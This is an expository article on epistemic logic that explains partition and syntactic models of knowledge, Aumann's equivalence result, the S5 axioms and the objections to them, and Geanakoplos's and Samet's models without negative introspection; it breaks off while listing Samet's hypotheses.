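# Syntactic and Semantic Models of Knowledge: Aumann's Equivalence Result and the S5 Assumptions

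## Knowledge as a partition of states and as a logic of sentences (1959–1976)

Epistemic logic is the formal study of what follows from a person's knowing something and what people can know about one another's knowledge. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists use two kinds of model for it. A semantic model starts with a set of possible states of the world and represents a person's knowledge by the states that the person's information doesn't rule out. A syntactic model starts with sentences, some of the form "Ann knows that ...", and rules for deducing one sentence from others. The game theorist Robert Aumann showed in lecture notes of 1989, which he published in 1999, that the two are equivalent in a precise sense, though a narrower one than the word suggests.

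Both kinds of model have a confusing number of names. Moscati (2007), in *Interactive and common knowledge of information partitions*, lists "Aumann structures", "knowledge space" and "state-space model" for the semantic kind. The names listed for the syntactic kind include "epistemic logic" and "Kripke structure", even though a Kripke structure is itself a set of possible worlds.

A small example illustrates both models. A coin has landed on a table. Ann has looked at it. Bob has not, but he saw Ann look, and she knows he saw her.

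### The coin as a set of states

A state of the world is a full description of one way things could be, including what everyone knows. The coin example needs only two states: h, in which the coin shows heads, and t, in which it shows tails. An event is a set of states, and it obtains at exactly the states it contains. "The coin shows heads" is the event {h}, and "the coin shows tails" is {t}. The event {h, t} obtains at both states, and the empty event ∅ obtains at neither. For any events E and F, the event "not E" contains every state outside E, and "E or F" contains every state that is in at least one of them.

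Each person's information divides the states into cells, which together form that person's information partition. Two states are in the same cell when the person cannot tell them apart. Ann has looked, so her cells are {h} and {t}. Bob has a single cell, {h, t}.

Person i knows an event E at a state if i's cell there lies inside E. Put differently, E obtains at every state that i cannot rule out. Write K_i(E) for the set of all states at which i knows E. This set is an event too, so another person can know it or fail to know it. For the coin:

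- K_Ann({h}) = {h}. At h Ann's cell is {h}, which lies inside {h}; at t her cell is {t}, which does not. Ann knows that the coin shows heads exactly when it does.
- K_Bob({h}) = ∅. Bob's cell is {h, t} at either state, and it is too big to fit inside {h}.
- K_Bob(K_Ann({h}) or K_Ann(not {h})) = {h, t}. The event "not {h}" is {t}, and K_Ann({t}) = {t}. Joining {h} and {t} gives {h, t}, and Bob's cell lies inside that.

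So whichever way the coin fell, Bob knows that Ann knows how it fell, though he doesn't know himself. Statements about knowledge of knowledge quickly become hard to follow in English, but in the partition model each further layer requires one more comparison of sets.

The drawback is that K_i depends only on which states an event contains, not on how the event is described. Moscati calls this property Substitutivity and gives a geometrical example. In the model, someone in a Euclidean world who knows that all the triangles in front of him are equilateral also knows that they are equiangular, because the two descriptions pick out the same states. An actual person could know one without having worked out the other.

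### The coin in sentences

The syntactic version uses letters instead of states. The coin needs only one letter, h, for "the coin shows heads". (The state is also called h, and the event is written {h}.) A formula is a finite sentence built from letters, "not", "or" and the operators k_i, where k_i means "person i knows that". The small k distinguishes this operator on sentences from the K that acts on events. Every letter is a formula, and if f and g are formulas, so are "not f", "f or g" and k_i f. This is the usual recursive definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives with "and" in place of "or". "If f then g" abbreviates "not f, or g".

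Suppose the coin shows heads. The facts computed above become

- k_Ann h
- not k_Bob h
- k_Bob(k_Ann h or k_Ann not h)

Deduction replaces the cells as the way to work out what a person knows. One can use ordinary propositional logic, including the rule that f and "if f then g" together yield g. The system called S5 adds a few axioms about knowledge, one of which is that whatever a person knows is true. For example, given the premises h and k_Bob(k_Ann h or k_Ann not h), one can ask whether Ann knows that the coin shows heads.

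1. What Bob knows is true, so k_Ann h or k_Ann not h.
2. What Ann knows is true, so if k_Ann not h, then not h.
3. But h is a premise. Hence not k_Ann not h.
4. From lines 1 and 3, k_Ann h.

The coin model alone shows that no derivation from the same premises can reach k_Bob h. The S5 axioms are true at both states of the model, and deduction never leads from formulas that are true at a state to one that is false there. At state h, both premises are true and k_Bob h is false.

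This argument depends on a restriction that is easy to overlook. S5's rule of necessitation lets us infer that everyone knows a formula only when that formula follows from the axioms alone, without further premises. Negri, in *Kripke completeness revisited*, attributes considerable confusion in the literature to careless statements of this rule. If it applied to assumptions, every truth would imply its own necessity. In the coin example, we could then infer k_Bob h directly from h, so Bob would know the face of a coin he has never seen.

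### Kripke, Hintikka and Aumann

The logic of sentences about knowledge came before the partition model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dates the modern formal study of epistemic logic to G. H. von Wright's work of 1951. Through the 1950s, the wider field of modal logic, the logic of "necessarily" and "possibly", consisted mostly of rival lists of axioms that logicians chose by intuition. Logicians had no agreed account of what makes a sentence with such an operator true.

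Saul Kripke supplied one for necessity in *A completeness theorem in modal logic* (1959), which deals with S5 enlarged with quantifiers and equality. A model there is a set of "possible worlds", one of them singled out as the real one, and a proposition is necessary if it is true in all of them. Every world counts as possible from every other. If "necessarily" is read as "knows that", such a model fits Bob, who can rule out nothing, but not Ann.

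In *Semantical Analysis of Modal Logic I*, Kripke (1963) made possibility relative to a world. A relation R determines which worlds are possible from a given world, and a proposition is necessary in a world if it is true in every world possible from there. The models for S5 are those in which R is an equivalence relation, which divides the worlds into separate cells. If Ann and Bob each have their own equivalence relation, each therefore has their own partition.

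The 1963 paper also stopped identifying worlds with truth assignments, a less conspicuous change that matters just as much for knowledge. In 1959 a world was an assignment of true or false to the letters, so two different worlds could never agree on every letter. Kripke dropped this identification as inconvenient for logics other than S5, but S5 also needs distinct worlds that agree on every letter once there are two knowers. Suppose Bob may have peeked at the coin while Ann's back was turned. There are then four states: h0 and t0, in which he did not peek, and h1 and t1, in which he did. The coin shows heads at both h0 and h1, which differ only in what Bob knows. If h is the only letter, the 1959 definition would treat them as the same world.

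Kripke also proved completeness, which for these logics means that the derivable formulas are exactly the ones true in all models of the matching kind. His proof uses a systematic search for a counterexample. For the formula "if h then k_Bob h", the search starts with a world in which the formula is false, so h is true there and k_Bob h is false. There must then be another world, possible for Bob, in which h is false, so the procedure adds one. The search halts without a contradiction, leaving two worlds, heads and tails, both possible for Bob, which make up his half of the coin model. If every branch of the search had led to a contradiction, the formula would have been derivable.

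Credit for this semantics is disputed. Negri names Arnould Bayart, Rudolf Carnap, Jaakko Hintikka, Stig Kanger, Richard Montague and Arthur Prior among those who anticipated parts of it. Hintikka, a Finnish philosopher, made knowledge itself his subject. In *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), he treated a person as knowing a proposition when it holds in every alternative compatible with what the person knows.

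It is common to describe Hintikka's book as Kripke's worlds with a new reading of the operator. Arló-Costa, in *Mainstream and Formal Epistemology*, a review of a book by Vincent Hendricks, objects to this with good reason. Hintikka worked with "model sets", which are consistent sets of sentences and may be very partial. A set containing nothing but the letter h qualifies, though it leaves open what Ann or Bob knows. (Hintikka later called the habit of saying "possible worlds" "a symptom of intellectual megalomania" and preferred "scenarios".)

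More important for later work, Hintikka's relation between alternatives can hold in one direction only. What I know does not exclude my having known more than I do. So Bob, who has not looked, may count among his alternatives a situation in which he has looked and seen heads. In that situation, tails is no longer an alternative. Liu (2013) explains in *What Epistemic Models Cannot Be* that Hintikka's relation is reflexive and transitive but need not be symmetric, and that Hintikka expressly rejected the principle that whoever does not know something knows that they do not know it. Such a relation need not divide situations into cells. A defender of partitions would reply that Bob can surely tell whether he has looked, so he could always distinguish the two situations. The disagreement is over what "possible for Bob" should mean, and the formalism alone cannot settle it.

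*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann 1976), a four-page paper, introduced cells to economics. Its result, now known as the agreement theorem, is that if two people start from the same probabilities, and their final probabilities for an event are common knowledge between them, then those final probabilities are equal. Ann and Bob are not a counterexample. If both started at one half for heads, Bob is still at one half and Ann has moved to one or zero, but Bob does not know which, so their final probabilities are not common knowledge.

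### Mutual and common knowledge

The theorem depends on the concept of common knowledge. An event is mutual knowledge in a group if every member knows it, and common knowledge if, in addition, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Moscati credits the concept to a 1969 book by the philosopher David Lewis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) agrees that Lewis gave the first full philosophical analysis, but traces the first mathematical one to a 1967 technical report by Morris Friedell. Aumann restated the idea in terms of partitions, which is apparently the form economists adopted.

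Bob's secret peek is an example of mutual knowledge without common knowledge. Ann has seen the coin but cannot tell whether Bob has, so her cells are {h0, h1} and {t0, t1}. Bob's are {h0, t0}, {h1} and {t1}. Heads is the event {h0, h1}. Suppose the true state is h1, where Bob peeked and saw heads. Ann's cell and Bob's cell both lie inside {h0, h1}, so heads is mutual knowledge. But Bob knows heads only at h1, and Ann's cell also contains h0, so she does not know that he knows, and common knowledge fails at this second step.

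Partitions make it possible to establish common knowledge without checking every item on the endless list. An event is self-evident if everyone knows it whenever it occurs, which means that at each of its states every person's cell lies inside it. An event E is common knowledge at a state exactly when some self-evident event occurs at that state and lies inside E.

Suppose F is self-evident and lies inside E. At every state of F, each person's cell lies inside F and hence inside E, so everyone knows E throughout F. F therefore lies inside the event "everyone knows E". Repeating this step puts F inside "everyone knows that everyone knows E", and so on without end, so E is common knowledge throughout F. Conversely, let C be the set of all states at which E is common knowledge. At any state in C, each person's cell lies inside every event in this infinite sequence, and therefore inside C, so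 C is self-evident. C also lies inside E, because each state belongs to its own cell, so nobody can know an event that does not obtain.

In the original coin model, {h} passes this test for Ann but not for Bob. The only nonempty event that passes for both is {h, t}. It is therefore common knowledge that Ann knows how the coin landed and that Bob does not, but heads is not common knowledge. If Ann now uncovers the coin and they watch each other look at it, Bob's cells become {h} and {t}, the event {h} is self-evident, and heads is common knowledge at h.

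After a possible secret peek, Ann and Bob have much less common knowledge. A self-evident event that contains h1 must also contain h0, because Ann cannot tell the two states apart. It must then contain t0, because Bob cannot tell h0 from t0, and t1, because Ann cannot tell t0 from t1. The only self-evident event containing h1 is therefore the set of all four states.

### What the partition leaves open

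All of these answers came from comparing small sets, which largely explains why economists adopted the model. But the answers also depended on which states the modeler chose to include. In the two-state model, Bob knew that Ann knows because there was no state in which Ann had not looked, although this knowledge was never stated as a premise. When the modeler added two states for the peek, Ann no longer knew that Bob was ignorant.

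This is awkward because a state is supposed to be a full description, including what everyone knows, yet h and t are only labels. We find out what Ann knows at h from her partition, but the states must exist before they can be partitioned. Kripke's completeness theorem doesn't resolve this, since it concerns the formulas that hold in all models and an economist works with one model.

Aumann had remarked in 1976 that the people in the model know one another's partitions, which makes the origin of those partitions more puzzling. In *Interactive epistemology I*, Aumann (1999) asks whether, in what sense and why the players can take the states and the partitions as given and commonly known. By then Samet had already built states out of sets of propositions, including propositions about who knows what, rather than treating states as primitive.

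## What the S5 axioms assume and why they yield a partition

Instead of assuming a partition, a modeler can start with the operator K_i, list the properties that knowledge ought to have, and work out which information structures fit them. Bacharach (1985) took this approach early on in *Some extensions of a claim of Aumann in an axiomatic model*. Samet (1990), in *Ignoring ignorance and Agreeing to Disagree*, credits Bacharach with first bringing epistemic logic into Aumann's model and with deriving the partition that Aumann had assumed. The properties are roughly the S5 axioms. If K_i applies to every event, these axioms imply a partition, so anyone who objects to partitions has to reject at least one axiom.

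### The axioms

S5 adds four axioms and one rule to propositional logic. Each has a version for formulas and a version for events. Below, Ω is the set of all states, E ∩ F is the set of states in both E and F, and ⊆ means "is a subset of".

| | For formulas | For events |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution | if k_i f and k_i(if f then g), then k_i g | K_i(E) ∩ K_i(not E or F) ⊆ K_i(F) |
| Truth | if k_i f, then f | K_i(E) ⊆ E |
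| Positive introspection | if k_i f, then k_i k_i f | K_i(E) ⊆ K_i(K_i(E)) |
| Negative introspection | if not k_i f, then k_i not k_i f | not K_i(E) ⊆ K_i(not K_i(E)) |
| Necessitation (rule) | from a tautology f, infer k_i f | K_i(Ω) = Ω |

The distribution axiom lets people draw conclusions from what they know. If Ann knows the coin shows heads, and knows heads means she wins, then she knows she wins. The truth axiom is the least controversial of the five. In *A Model for Knowledge*, a chapter of their textbook, Ronald Fagin, Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi write that philosophers have taken it to be the main difference between knowledge and belief.

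Under positive introspection, an agent who knows something knows that they know it. Under negative introspection, an agent who does not know something knows that they do not know it. Negative introspection is harmless for Bob and the coin, since he is aware that he hasn't looked. But the axiom covers every formula, including those Bob has never thought about and those he wrongly thinks he knows.

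Necessitation applies only to tautologies, formulas that follow from the axioms without further premises. Its counterpart for events is that everyone knows Ω, the event that obtains at every state.

For n people, S5_n has one copy of this list per person and no axiom connecting one person's knowledge with another's. A few connections follow anyway. *Knowledge in Multi-Agent Systems* (Lomuscio, van der Meyden and Ryan, 2018) gives the example that if Ann knows f, Bob cannot know not f. This follows from the truth axiom alone, because otherwise f and not f would both hold.

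### Positive introspection is redundant

Truth and negative introspection imply positive introspection, given ordinary reasoning. *An Epistemic Perspective on Agent Awareness* (2025) gives the full derivation. The subscripts are unnecessary when there is only one person.

1. By truth, if k not k f, then not k f. Turned around: if k f, then not k not k f.
2. Negative introspection, applied to the formula "not k f", gives: if not k not k f, then k not k not k f.
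3. Negative introspection applied to f, and turned around, gives: if not k not k f, then k f. This is a tautology, so by necessitation the person knows it, and by distribution, if k not k not k f, then k k f.
4. Chaining these together: if k f, then k k f.

Suppose Ann knows that the coin shows heads. She can't know that she is ignorant of this, because she isn't. By negative introspection, she therefore knows that she doesn't know she is ignorant. But she can also work out that if she were ignorant, she would know it. So she concludes that she knows the coin shows heads.

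Many authors list positive introspection even though it is redundant, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives philosophical transparency as the reason. Because of this redundancy, anyone who rejects positive introspection but keeps truth, distribution and necessitation must also reject negative introspection.

### From a partition to the axioms and back

Given a partition, I(ω) denotes the cell that contains the state ω and, as before, K(E) is the set of states whose cells lie inside E. Truth holds because every state belongs to its own cell. Distribution holds because a cell that lies inside both E and "not E or F" must lie inside F. Necessitation holds because every cell lies inside Ω. Introspection holds because all the states in a cell have the same cell, so K(E) contains either all of them or none. If the person knows E at ω, they know it throughout I(ω), so they know that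 they know it. If they do not know E at ω, they do not know it anywhere in I(ω), so they know that they do not know it.

The converse is Proposition 1.6 of Aumann's 1999 paper. It starts with an operator K that assigns an event to every subset of Ω and satisfies three conditions, which Aumann numbers 1.31 to 1.33:

- K(E) ⊆ E.
- If E ⊆ F, then K(E) ⊆ K(F).
- not K(E) ⊆ K(not K(E)).

The outer two are truth and negative introspection. The middle one, monotonicity, does the work of distribution and necessitation. Aumann then defines

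I(ω) = not K(not {ω}).

K(not {ω}) is the event that the person knows ω is not the true state, so I(ω) is the set of states at which the person cannot rule ω out. In the coin example, not {h} is {t}. Bob never knows {t}, so K_Bob({t}) = ∅ and his I(h) is {h, t}. Ann knows {t} at t, so her I(h) is {h}. These are the cells that contain h in Bob's and Ann's partitions.

We can show that the S5 axioms always yield a partition by using self-evident events. An event E is self-evident for a person if they know E whenever it occurs. By the truth axiom, a person can know only events that occur, so E is self-evident exactly when K(E) = E.

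1. By the third condition, not K(E) is self-evident for every event E.
2. If E is self-evident, so is not E. For then E = K(E), so not E is the same event as not K(E).
3. K(E) is therefore self-evident too, since it is the complement of not K(E). This is positive introspection again, in a line.
4. The union U of any collection of self-evident events is self-evident. Each member F lies inside U, so by monotonicity F = K(F) lies inside K(U). With complements available, the same goes for intersections.
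5. K(E) is the largest self-evident event inside E. If F is self-evident and lies inside E, then F = K(F) ⊆ K(E).
6. K(not {ω}) is thus the largest self-evident event that omits ω, and its complement I(ω) is the smallest one that contains ω.

Now suppose ω′ belongs to I(ω). Since I(ω) is a self-evident event containing ω′, it contains I(ω′), the smallest such event. If ω were not in I(ω′), removing I(ω′) from I(ω) would leave a smaller self-evident event that still contained ω, which is impossible. So ω belongs to I(ω′), and by the same reasoning I(ω′) contains I(ω), which makes the two sets equal. Any two of these sets that share a state are therefore equal, so the sets partition Ω.

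The partition also determines the original operator, since ω is in K(E) exactly when I(ω) ⊆ E. If ω is in K(E), then K(E) is a self-evident event containing ω, so I(ω) ⊆ K(E) ⊆ E. Conversely, if I(ω) ⊆ E, then I(ω) = K(I(ω)) ⊆ K(E), so ω is in K(E).

The proof assumes that K is defined for every subset of Ω, including single states and unions of any number of subsets. If K is defined only for some subsets, the S5 axioms can hold even when no partition generates K.

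### What each axiom contributes

A more general model shows what each axiom assumes. For each state, the modeler may choose any set of states as the ones possible for the person from there. The person knows E at a state if E obtains at every state possible from it. Distribution and necessitation hold whatever sets the modeler chooses. Each of the other three axioms corresponds to one property of the relation "possible from". The event not {z} can be used to show all three correspondences, because the person fails to know it exactly when z is possible.

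The truth axiom corresponds to reflexivity, which requires every state to be possible from itself. If x were not possible from x, the person at x would know the event not {x}, which is false at x.

Positive introspection corresponds to transitivity, which means that if y is possible from x and z is possible from y, then z is possible from x. Suppose instead that z is not possible from x. Then at x the person knows that the state is not z. At y they don't know this, because z is possible from y. Since they can't rule out y at x, they don't know at x that they know the state is not z, which violates positive introspection.

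Negative introspection corresponds to the Euclidean property: if states y and z are both possible from x, then z is possible from y. If z were not possible from y, the person at x would not know that z is not the true state, but at y they would know it. Because they cannot rule out y at x, they would not know that they lack this knowledge, which violates negative introspection.

A relation that is reflexive and Euclidean is an equivalence relation, so it divides the states into cells. It is symmetric because if y is possible from x, then x is possible from y by the Euclidean property, since reflexivity makes x possible from x as well. It is transitive because if y is possible from x and z is possible from y, then x and z are both possible from y by symmetry, so z is possible from x by the Euclidean property.

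A theorem of Samet's restates this in terms of knowledge. A state is possible for a person if everything they now know is true in it. Given truth and positive introspection, the possible states are exactly those in which the person knows everything they know now, and possibly more. If negative introspection also holds, they are exactly the states in which the person knows the same things as now. Hintikka assumed truth and positive introspection but not negative introspection, so his relation between alternatives need not be symmetric.

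### The defence from signals

Economists and computer scientists usually argue for S5 from signals, without mentioning introspection. Suppose each person receives a signal determined by the state. A person cannot distinguish two states that give them the same signal. Let "Ann knows E" mean that E holds at every state where Ann would receive the signal she actually received. Giving Ann the same signal is an equivalence relation between states because it is defined by equality of signals. It therefore partitions the states into cells, each containing all the states that give her a particular signal, and all the S5 axioms follow immediately.

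Card games fit this description well. In an example from *A Model for Knowledge*, a deck has three cards, A, B and C. Two players take one each and the third stays face down, so there are six states. Suppose Ann holds A and Bob holds B. Ann's signal is her own card, so she cannot rule out that Bob holds C. She knows that he holds B or C, and that he does not know she has A. The model must also include the state in which Ann holds B and Bob holds C, even though Ann knows it isn't the true one, because for all she knows Bob holds C, and in that case he cannot rule out that she holds B.

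Computer scientists use the same definition for networks. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, describe a system of components, each in some local state. The global state consists of these local states and the state of the environment. A component knows a fact if the fact is true in every global state in which that component has the same local state. Halpern and Moses, in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, generalize this from local states to any "view" that the designer assigns to a processor as a function of its history. The S5 properties still hold for both individual and common knowledge.

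This kind of knowledge does not require introspection. A thermostat that registers only temperature does not know the humidity. Since it does not know the humidity in any state with the same reading, it also "knows that it does not know" the humidity. Fagin and colleagues state explicitly that their notion is external, meaning that a designer uses it to reason about the system, and the component cannot answer questions based on it.

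An economist usually wants more than that, because the people in the model are supposed to act on what they know. To act on her signal, Ann must know which states would have produced it. Suppose a smoke alarm sounds if there is smoke and is silent otherwise. If Ann hears nothing in the two-state model, she knows that there is no smoke. But a person who had never heard of smoke alarms would learn nothing from the silence, even with the same two states and signals. The modeler can add states in which the alarm is broken, so that silence no longer excludes smoke, but then Ann must also know how the signal depends on the alarm's condition. At some point the modeler has to assume that she knows how the signal depends on the state. She cannot learn this from the signals, because every cell in the model presupposes it.

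On the signal reading, S5 is a minimum for knowledge, and a particular system may obey further laws. Fagin and colleagues consider an Alice who does not know whether p is true. She does know that if p is true, Bob knows it, and that if p is false, he does not know that it is false. The S5 axioms allow this. But suppose Alice and Bob are robots that never forget and send only honest messages, and p concerns the weather. If p were false, neither robot would know it. Bob could then send the message "I don't know p", from which Alice could infer that p is false. But the robots cannot discover the weather just by talking to each other, so p must be true. Alice can reason the same way, so she knows p, which contradicts the assumption that she does not. If p is instead "the line between us is working", the situation is possible. Alice sends a greeting, it arrives, and she waits without knowing whether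 it did.

### Negative introspection and false belief

Negative introspection is trivial on the signal reading, but few accept it as a claim about knowledge in the ordinary sense. The textbook *Logic 2* gives two arguments against it. The first compares our world with one in which you are a brain in a vat, receiving the experiences of a person with hands. In the vat world, you cannot rule out that you are in the ordinary world. But in the ordinary world you can rule out the vat, or you wouldn't know that you have hands, so possibility is not symmetric.

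A partition must put the ordinary world and the vat world either in the same cell or in different cells. If experience is the signal, the two worlds share a cell and nobody knows they have hands. If they are in different cells, the brain in the vat knows that it is a brain in a vat. In practice the modeler leaves out the vat world, and Ann then knows that she has hands because the model contains no state in which she lacks them. Leaving it out is sensible in a model of an auction, but it doesn't answer the argument.

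In the second, more ordinary case, Ann has misleading evidence that f is false. She believes not f and believes that she knows it, but f is true, so she doesn't. Because her beliefs are consistent, she does not also believe that she doesn't know not f. She therefore does not know that she doesn't know it, and negative introspection fails. On the signal reading, Ann's signal is compatible with f, which is enough to establish that she does not know not f. If she thinks otherwise, she has misjudged what her signal supports, and partition models cannot represent that kind of mistake.

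The clash becomes sharper when belief enters the logic. Take four principles:

- Negative introspection holds for knowledge.
- Nobody believes both f and not f.
- Whoever knows f believes f.
- Whoever believes f believes that they know f.

Suppose Ann believes f without knowing it. By the last principle, she believes that she knows f. By negative introspection, she knows that she does not know f, so by the third principle she believes that she does not know f. These two beliefs contradict each other, which the second principle forbids. Ann therefore knows everything she believes. Since whatever she knows is true, she has no false beliefs.

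The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this collapse of belief into knowledge to Kraus and Lehmann in 1986. Wiebe van der Hoek later proved that the collapse requires all four principles, since any three of them have a model in which knowledge and belief differ. One way to avoid it is to give up the last principle, on the ground that people hold many beliefs tentatively, without claiming to know them. This helps only a little, because Wiśniewski (2025), in *Doxastic Arrogance Paradox*, sets out a derivation from the first three alone that whoever believes they know f does know f. If someone believed they knew Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, the conjecture would then have to be true.

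Weakening negative introspection does not help much either. Wiśniewski replaces it with the principle that if f is false, the person knows that they do not know f. This principle follows from truth and negative introspection but does not imply negative introspection. If f is false, Ann knows, and so believes, that she does not know f. By consistency, she then does not believe that she knows f. So if she believes that she knows f, f is true. Adding the fourth principle rules out false belief again.

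Halpern proposed restricting the third principle, that knowing implies believing, to formulas that do not mention knowledge or belief. This blocks the derivation, because Ann can now know that she does not know f without believing it. The restriction should suit anyone who uses S5 as an account of information, since Ann's signal can establish that she does not know f even if she never draws that conclusion. But if Ann can "know" things she doesn't believe, this is no longer the kind of knowledge philosophers were discussing.

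Negative introspection also raises a computational worry, because a reasoner that can list everything it knows may have no way to confirm that an item is not on the list. Several philosophers, including Wolfgang Lenzen and Franz von Kutschera in the 1970s, have proposed logics that keep truth and positive introspection but replace negative introspection with something weaker.

### Margins for error

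Hintikka had kept positive introspection. For him, claiming to know f means committing oneself to f whatever one may learn later, so in every alternative the person still knows f, and therefore knows that they know it. Timothy Williamson objected in 2000 that positive introspection fails for knowledge from slightly inexact observation.

Suppose Ann is looking at a distant tree that is 600 inches tall. Her eyesight is not accurate to the inch, so if the tree is n + 1 inches tall, she does not know that it isn't n inches tall. Ann has thought about her eyesight and knows this for every n. She also knows that the tree is not 0 inches tall, since she can see it.

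1. Ann knows that the tree is not 0 inches tall. By positive introspection, she knows that she knows this.
2. She knows that if the tree were 1 inch tall, she would not know that it isn't 0 inches tall.
3. By distribution and necessitation she puts these together, and so knows that the tree is not 1 inch tall.
4. The same steps take her from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, and eventually to 600.

Ann ends up knowing that the tree is not 600 inches tall, when in fact it is. One of the assumptions must be false, and Williamson rejects positive introspection. Without it, the argument stops after the first round or so, because each step uses up one level of knowledge about knowledge. Anyone who rejects positive introspection but keeps S5's assumptions of truth and ideal reasoning must also reject negative introspection.

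The premise about eyesight fails in a partition model. Suppose that heights from 590 to 610 inches look the same to Ann and form one cell. If the tree is 590 inches tall, she knows that it is not 589, just an inch less. This seems absurd if the states are just heights, but less so if a state also includes how the tree looks. The look is then the signal. Ann knows it exactly, and each look is compatible with a range of heights, so when the tree's height is at the edge of that range, she does know that it is not an inch beyond it.

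A defender of Williamson can reply that people discriminate between looks no more perfectly than between trees. If two looks can be so close that Ann cannot tell them apart, the same argument applies to looks instead of heights. The dispute therefore depends on whether people can identify anything about their own situation without error. A card player can, for practical purposes, but it is much less clear that someone judging distances by eye can, and in that case a partition is at best a convenient approximation.

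### Logical omniscience

The remaining problem, which arises even without the introspection axioms, is that everyone knows every logical consequence of what they know. Suppose g follows logically from f. Then "if f then g" is a tautology, and by necessitation Ann knows it. If she also knows f, distribution implies that she knows g. Necessitation also applies to its own results. If f is a tautology, so is "Ann knows f", and so is "Bob knows that Ann knows f", and so on. It is therefore common knowledge that everyone knows all tautologies and all logical consequences of what they know.

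Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, distinguishes seven versions of logical omniscience, including knowing every valid sentence and knowing "f or g" for any g whenever one knows f. The strongest, that people know everything their knowledge entails, implies the other six. Weakening the requirements on the relation between states does not solve the problem, because distribution and necessitation hold for every such relation.

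Hintikka saw the problem in 1962 and tried to justify the rule instead of changing it. He called Ann's statement that she does not know g "indefensible" if some argument she would accept leads from what she knows to g. Jago objects that this notion does not match the logic. Some sentences are too long for anyone to read, and an intuitionist, who rejects parts of classical logic, will refuse some of the steps. Conversely, nearly everyone accepts at once that nothing is both red and green all over, yet no axiom of epistemic logic implies that they know it. One can repair the definition by requiring a proof instead of an argument Ann would accept. But then "Ann's ignorance of g is indefensible" means only that g follows from what she knows, which restates the rule instead of justifying it.

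By 1975 Hintikka had changed his mind and allowed "impossible possible worlds", alternatives with contradictions too well hidden for the person to notice. This blocks omniscience, because a mathematician who has not yet seen a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem can count among the alternatives a world in which it fails. But some alternatives are then no longer ways things could be, so they cannot be states of the world in Aumann's sense.

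Most economists and computer scientists accept omniscience as a property of information. If "Ann knows g" means that g follows from her information, the closure conditions are hardly surprising. *A Model for Knowledge* uses the muddy children puzzle to show where omniscience becomes a demanding assumption. Each child can see the others' foreheads but not their own, and their father announces that at least one is muddy. He then asks repeatedly whether anyone knows if their own forehead is muddy, and the children work it out from one another's earlier answers of "no". A child who is slow at logic may have all the information needed and still be unable to answer. The others would then draw the wrong conclusion from that child's silence, so the solution requires common knowledge that every child reasons perfectly.

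*Knowing that you do not know everything* (2026) interprets the states outside K(Ω) as those in which a person lacks the capacity to take in all the information that the state space contains. S5 has no such states, so a partition cannot represent this limitation. Dropping necessitation from the list of axioms does not create any. By truth, K(∅) lies inside ∅, so the person never knows the empty event, and not K(∅) is all of Ω. By negative introspection, Ω then lies inside K(Ω). A person with this limitation must therefore violate truth or negative introspection.

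A related objection concerns people who can reason about arithmetic, since they can code sentences as numbers and so construct sentences that refer to themselves. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) argues that S5 then satisfies the conditions of Löb's theorem, by which a system that proves "if f is provable, then f" also proves f. If we replace provability with knowledge, the truth axiom gives us "if f is known, then f" for every f, so every sentence becomes derivable. A shorter argument also yields a contradiction. Let L be the sentence "Ann does not know L". If she knew L, it would be true, and she would not know it. So she does not know L, which is what L states. We derived L without premises, so by necessitation Ann knows L, which contradicts L.

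The argument uses truth and necessitation but not introspection, so giving up negative introspection would not avoid it. The restricted language of S5 avoids it because formulas are finite strings built from letters, and none can refer to itself. The coin model, in which every axiom is true, shows that S5 in this language is consistent.

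## Models that drop negative introspection (1985–1998)

To see what negative introspection contributes, we can drop it and keep the rest of S5. The usual example has two states. Dr. Watson spends a night near a guard dog. If the dog barks, he hears it and knows that it barked. If the dog stays silent, he doesn't notice the silence and still considers both states possible. Let P(ω) be the set of states that he considers possible at ω. Then P(bark) = {bark} and P(silent) = {bark, silent}. Watson knows an event at ω if P(ω) lies inside it, so

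- K({bark}) = {bark}
- K({silent}) = ∅
- K({bark, silent}) = {bark, silent}

In the state "silent", Watson does not know that the dog barked, and the event not K({bark}) is {silent}. To know that he doesn't know this, he would have to know {silent}, and he never does. Negative introspection therefore fails, while the other S5 axioms still hold. The two possibility sets overlap without being equal, so they do not form a partition.

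Sherlock Holmes would reason that if the dog had barked, he would know it, and since he doesn't know it, the dog was silent. Watson knows the first premise in both states, because the equivalent event, "the dog was silent, or Watson knows that it barked", contains both. He lacks only the second premise, that he doesn't know the dog barked. Negative introspection would supply that premise, and distribution would then give him the conclusion.

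Bacharach pointed out in 1985 that models without negative introspection allow more general information structures than partitions. The dog example comes from *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus* (Geanakoplos 2021), which first circulated in 1989. Geanakoplos took the dog from a Conan Doyle story and offers other readings of the same two possibility sets. Scientists might investigate gamma rays from a decaying ozone layer if there were any, but not notice if there were none. A gambler might take in the news that a horse is winning but ignore the news that it is losing.

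Samet gives a reason to drop negative introspection but keep positive introspection. Suppose propositions can be arbitrarily complex, but Ann cannot know any above a certain level of complexity. Suppose also that "not f" and "Ann knows f" are each at least as complex as f. If f is above Ann's limit, she does not know f. She also does not know that she does not know f, because "Ann does not know f" is above her limit too. Positive introspection can still hold if "Ann knows that she knows f" is no more complex than "Ann knows f".

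### Samet's states and the agreement theorem

Samet built his states from a countable set of propositions. For each proposition f and each person i, the set also contains "not f" and "i knows f". A state assigns true or false to every proposition, so that exactly one of f and "not f" is true. What Ann knows at a state determines which states are possible for her there. Aumann later adopted the idea of a state as a complete list of true sentences, but he also required the list to obey the rules of logic.

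Samet's definition requires no such rules. Under it, people need not know any tautologies, and "Ann knows f" and "Bob knows f" may be the same proposition. For example, if both learn everything from one newspaper, each proposition might be "f is in the newspaper". With positive introspection, f is then common knowledge whenever they both know it.

The agreement theorem holds in this setting without negative introspection. Samet's hypotheses are:

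- Truth and positive introspection hold for everyone at every state.
- Everyone has the same prior probabilities.
- Knowledge is finitely generated. For each person and state, some finite set of known propositions is such that whoever knows these also knows everything the person knows at that state.
- The set of states is closed. If a sequence of states eventually settles on a truth value for every proposition, the resulting state also belongs to the model.
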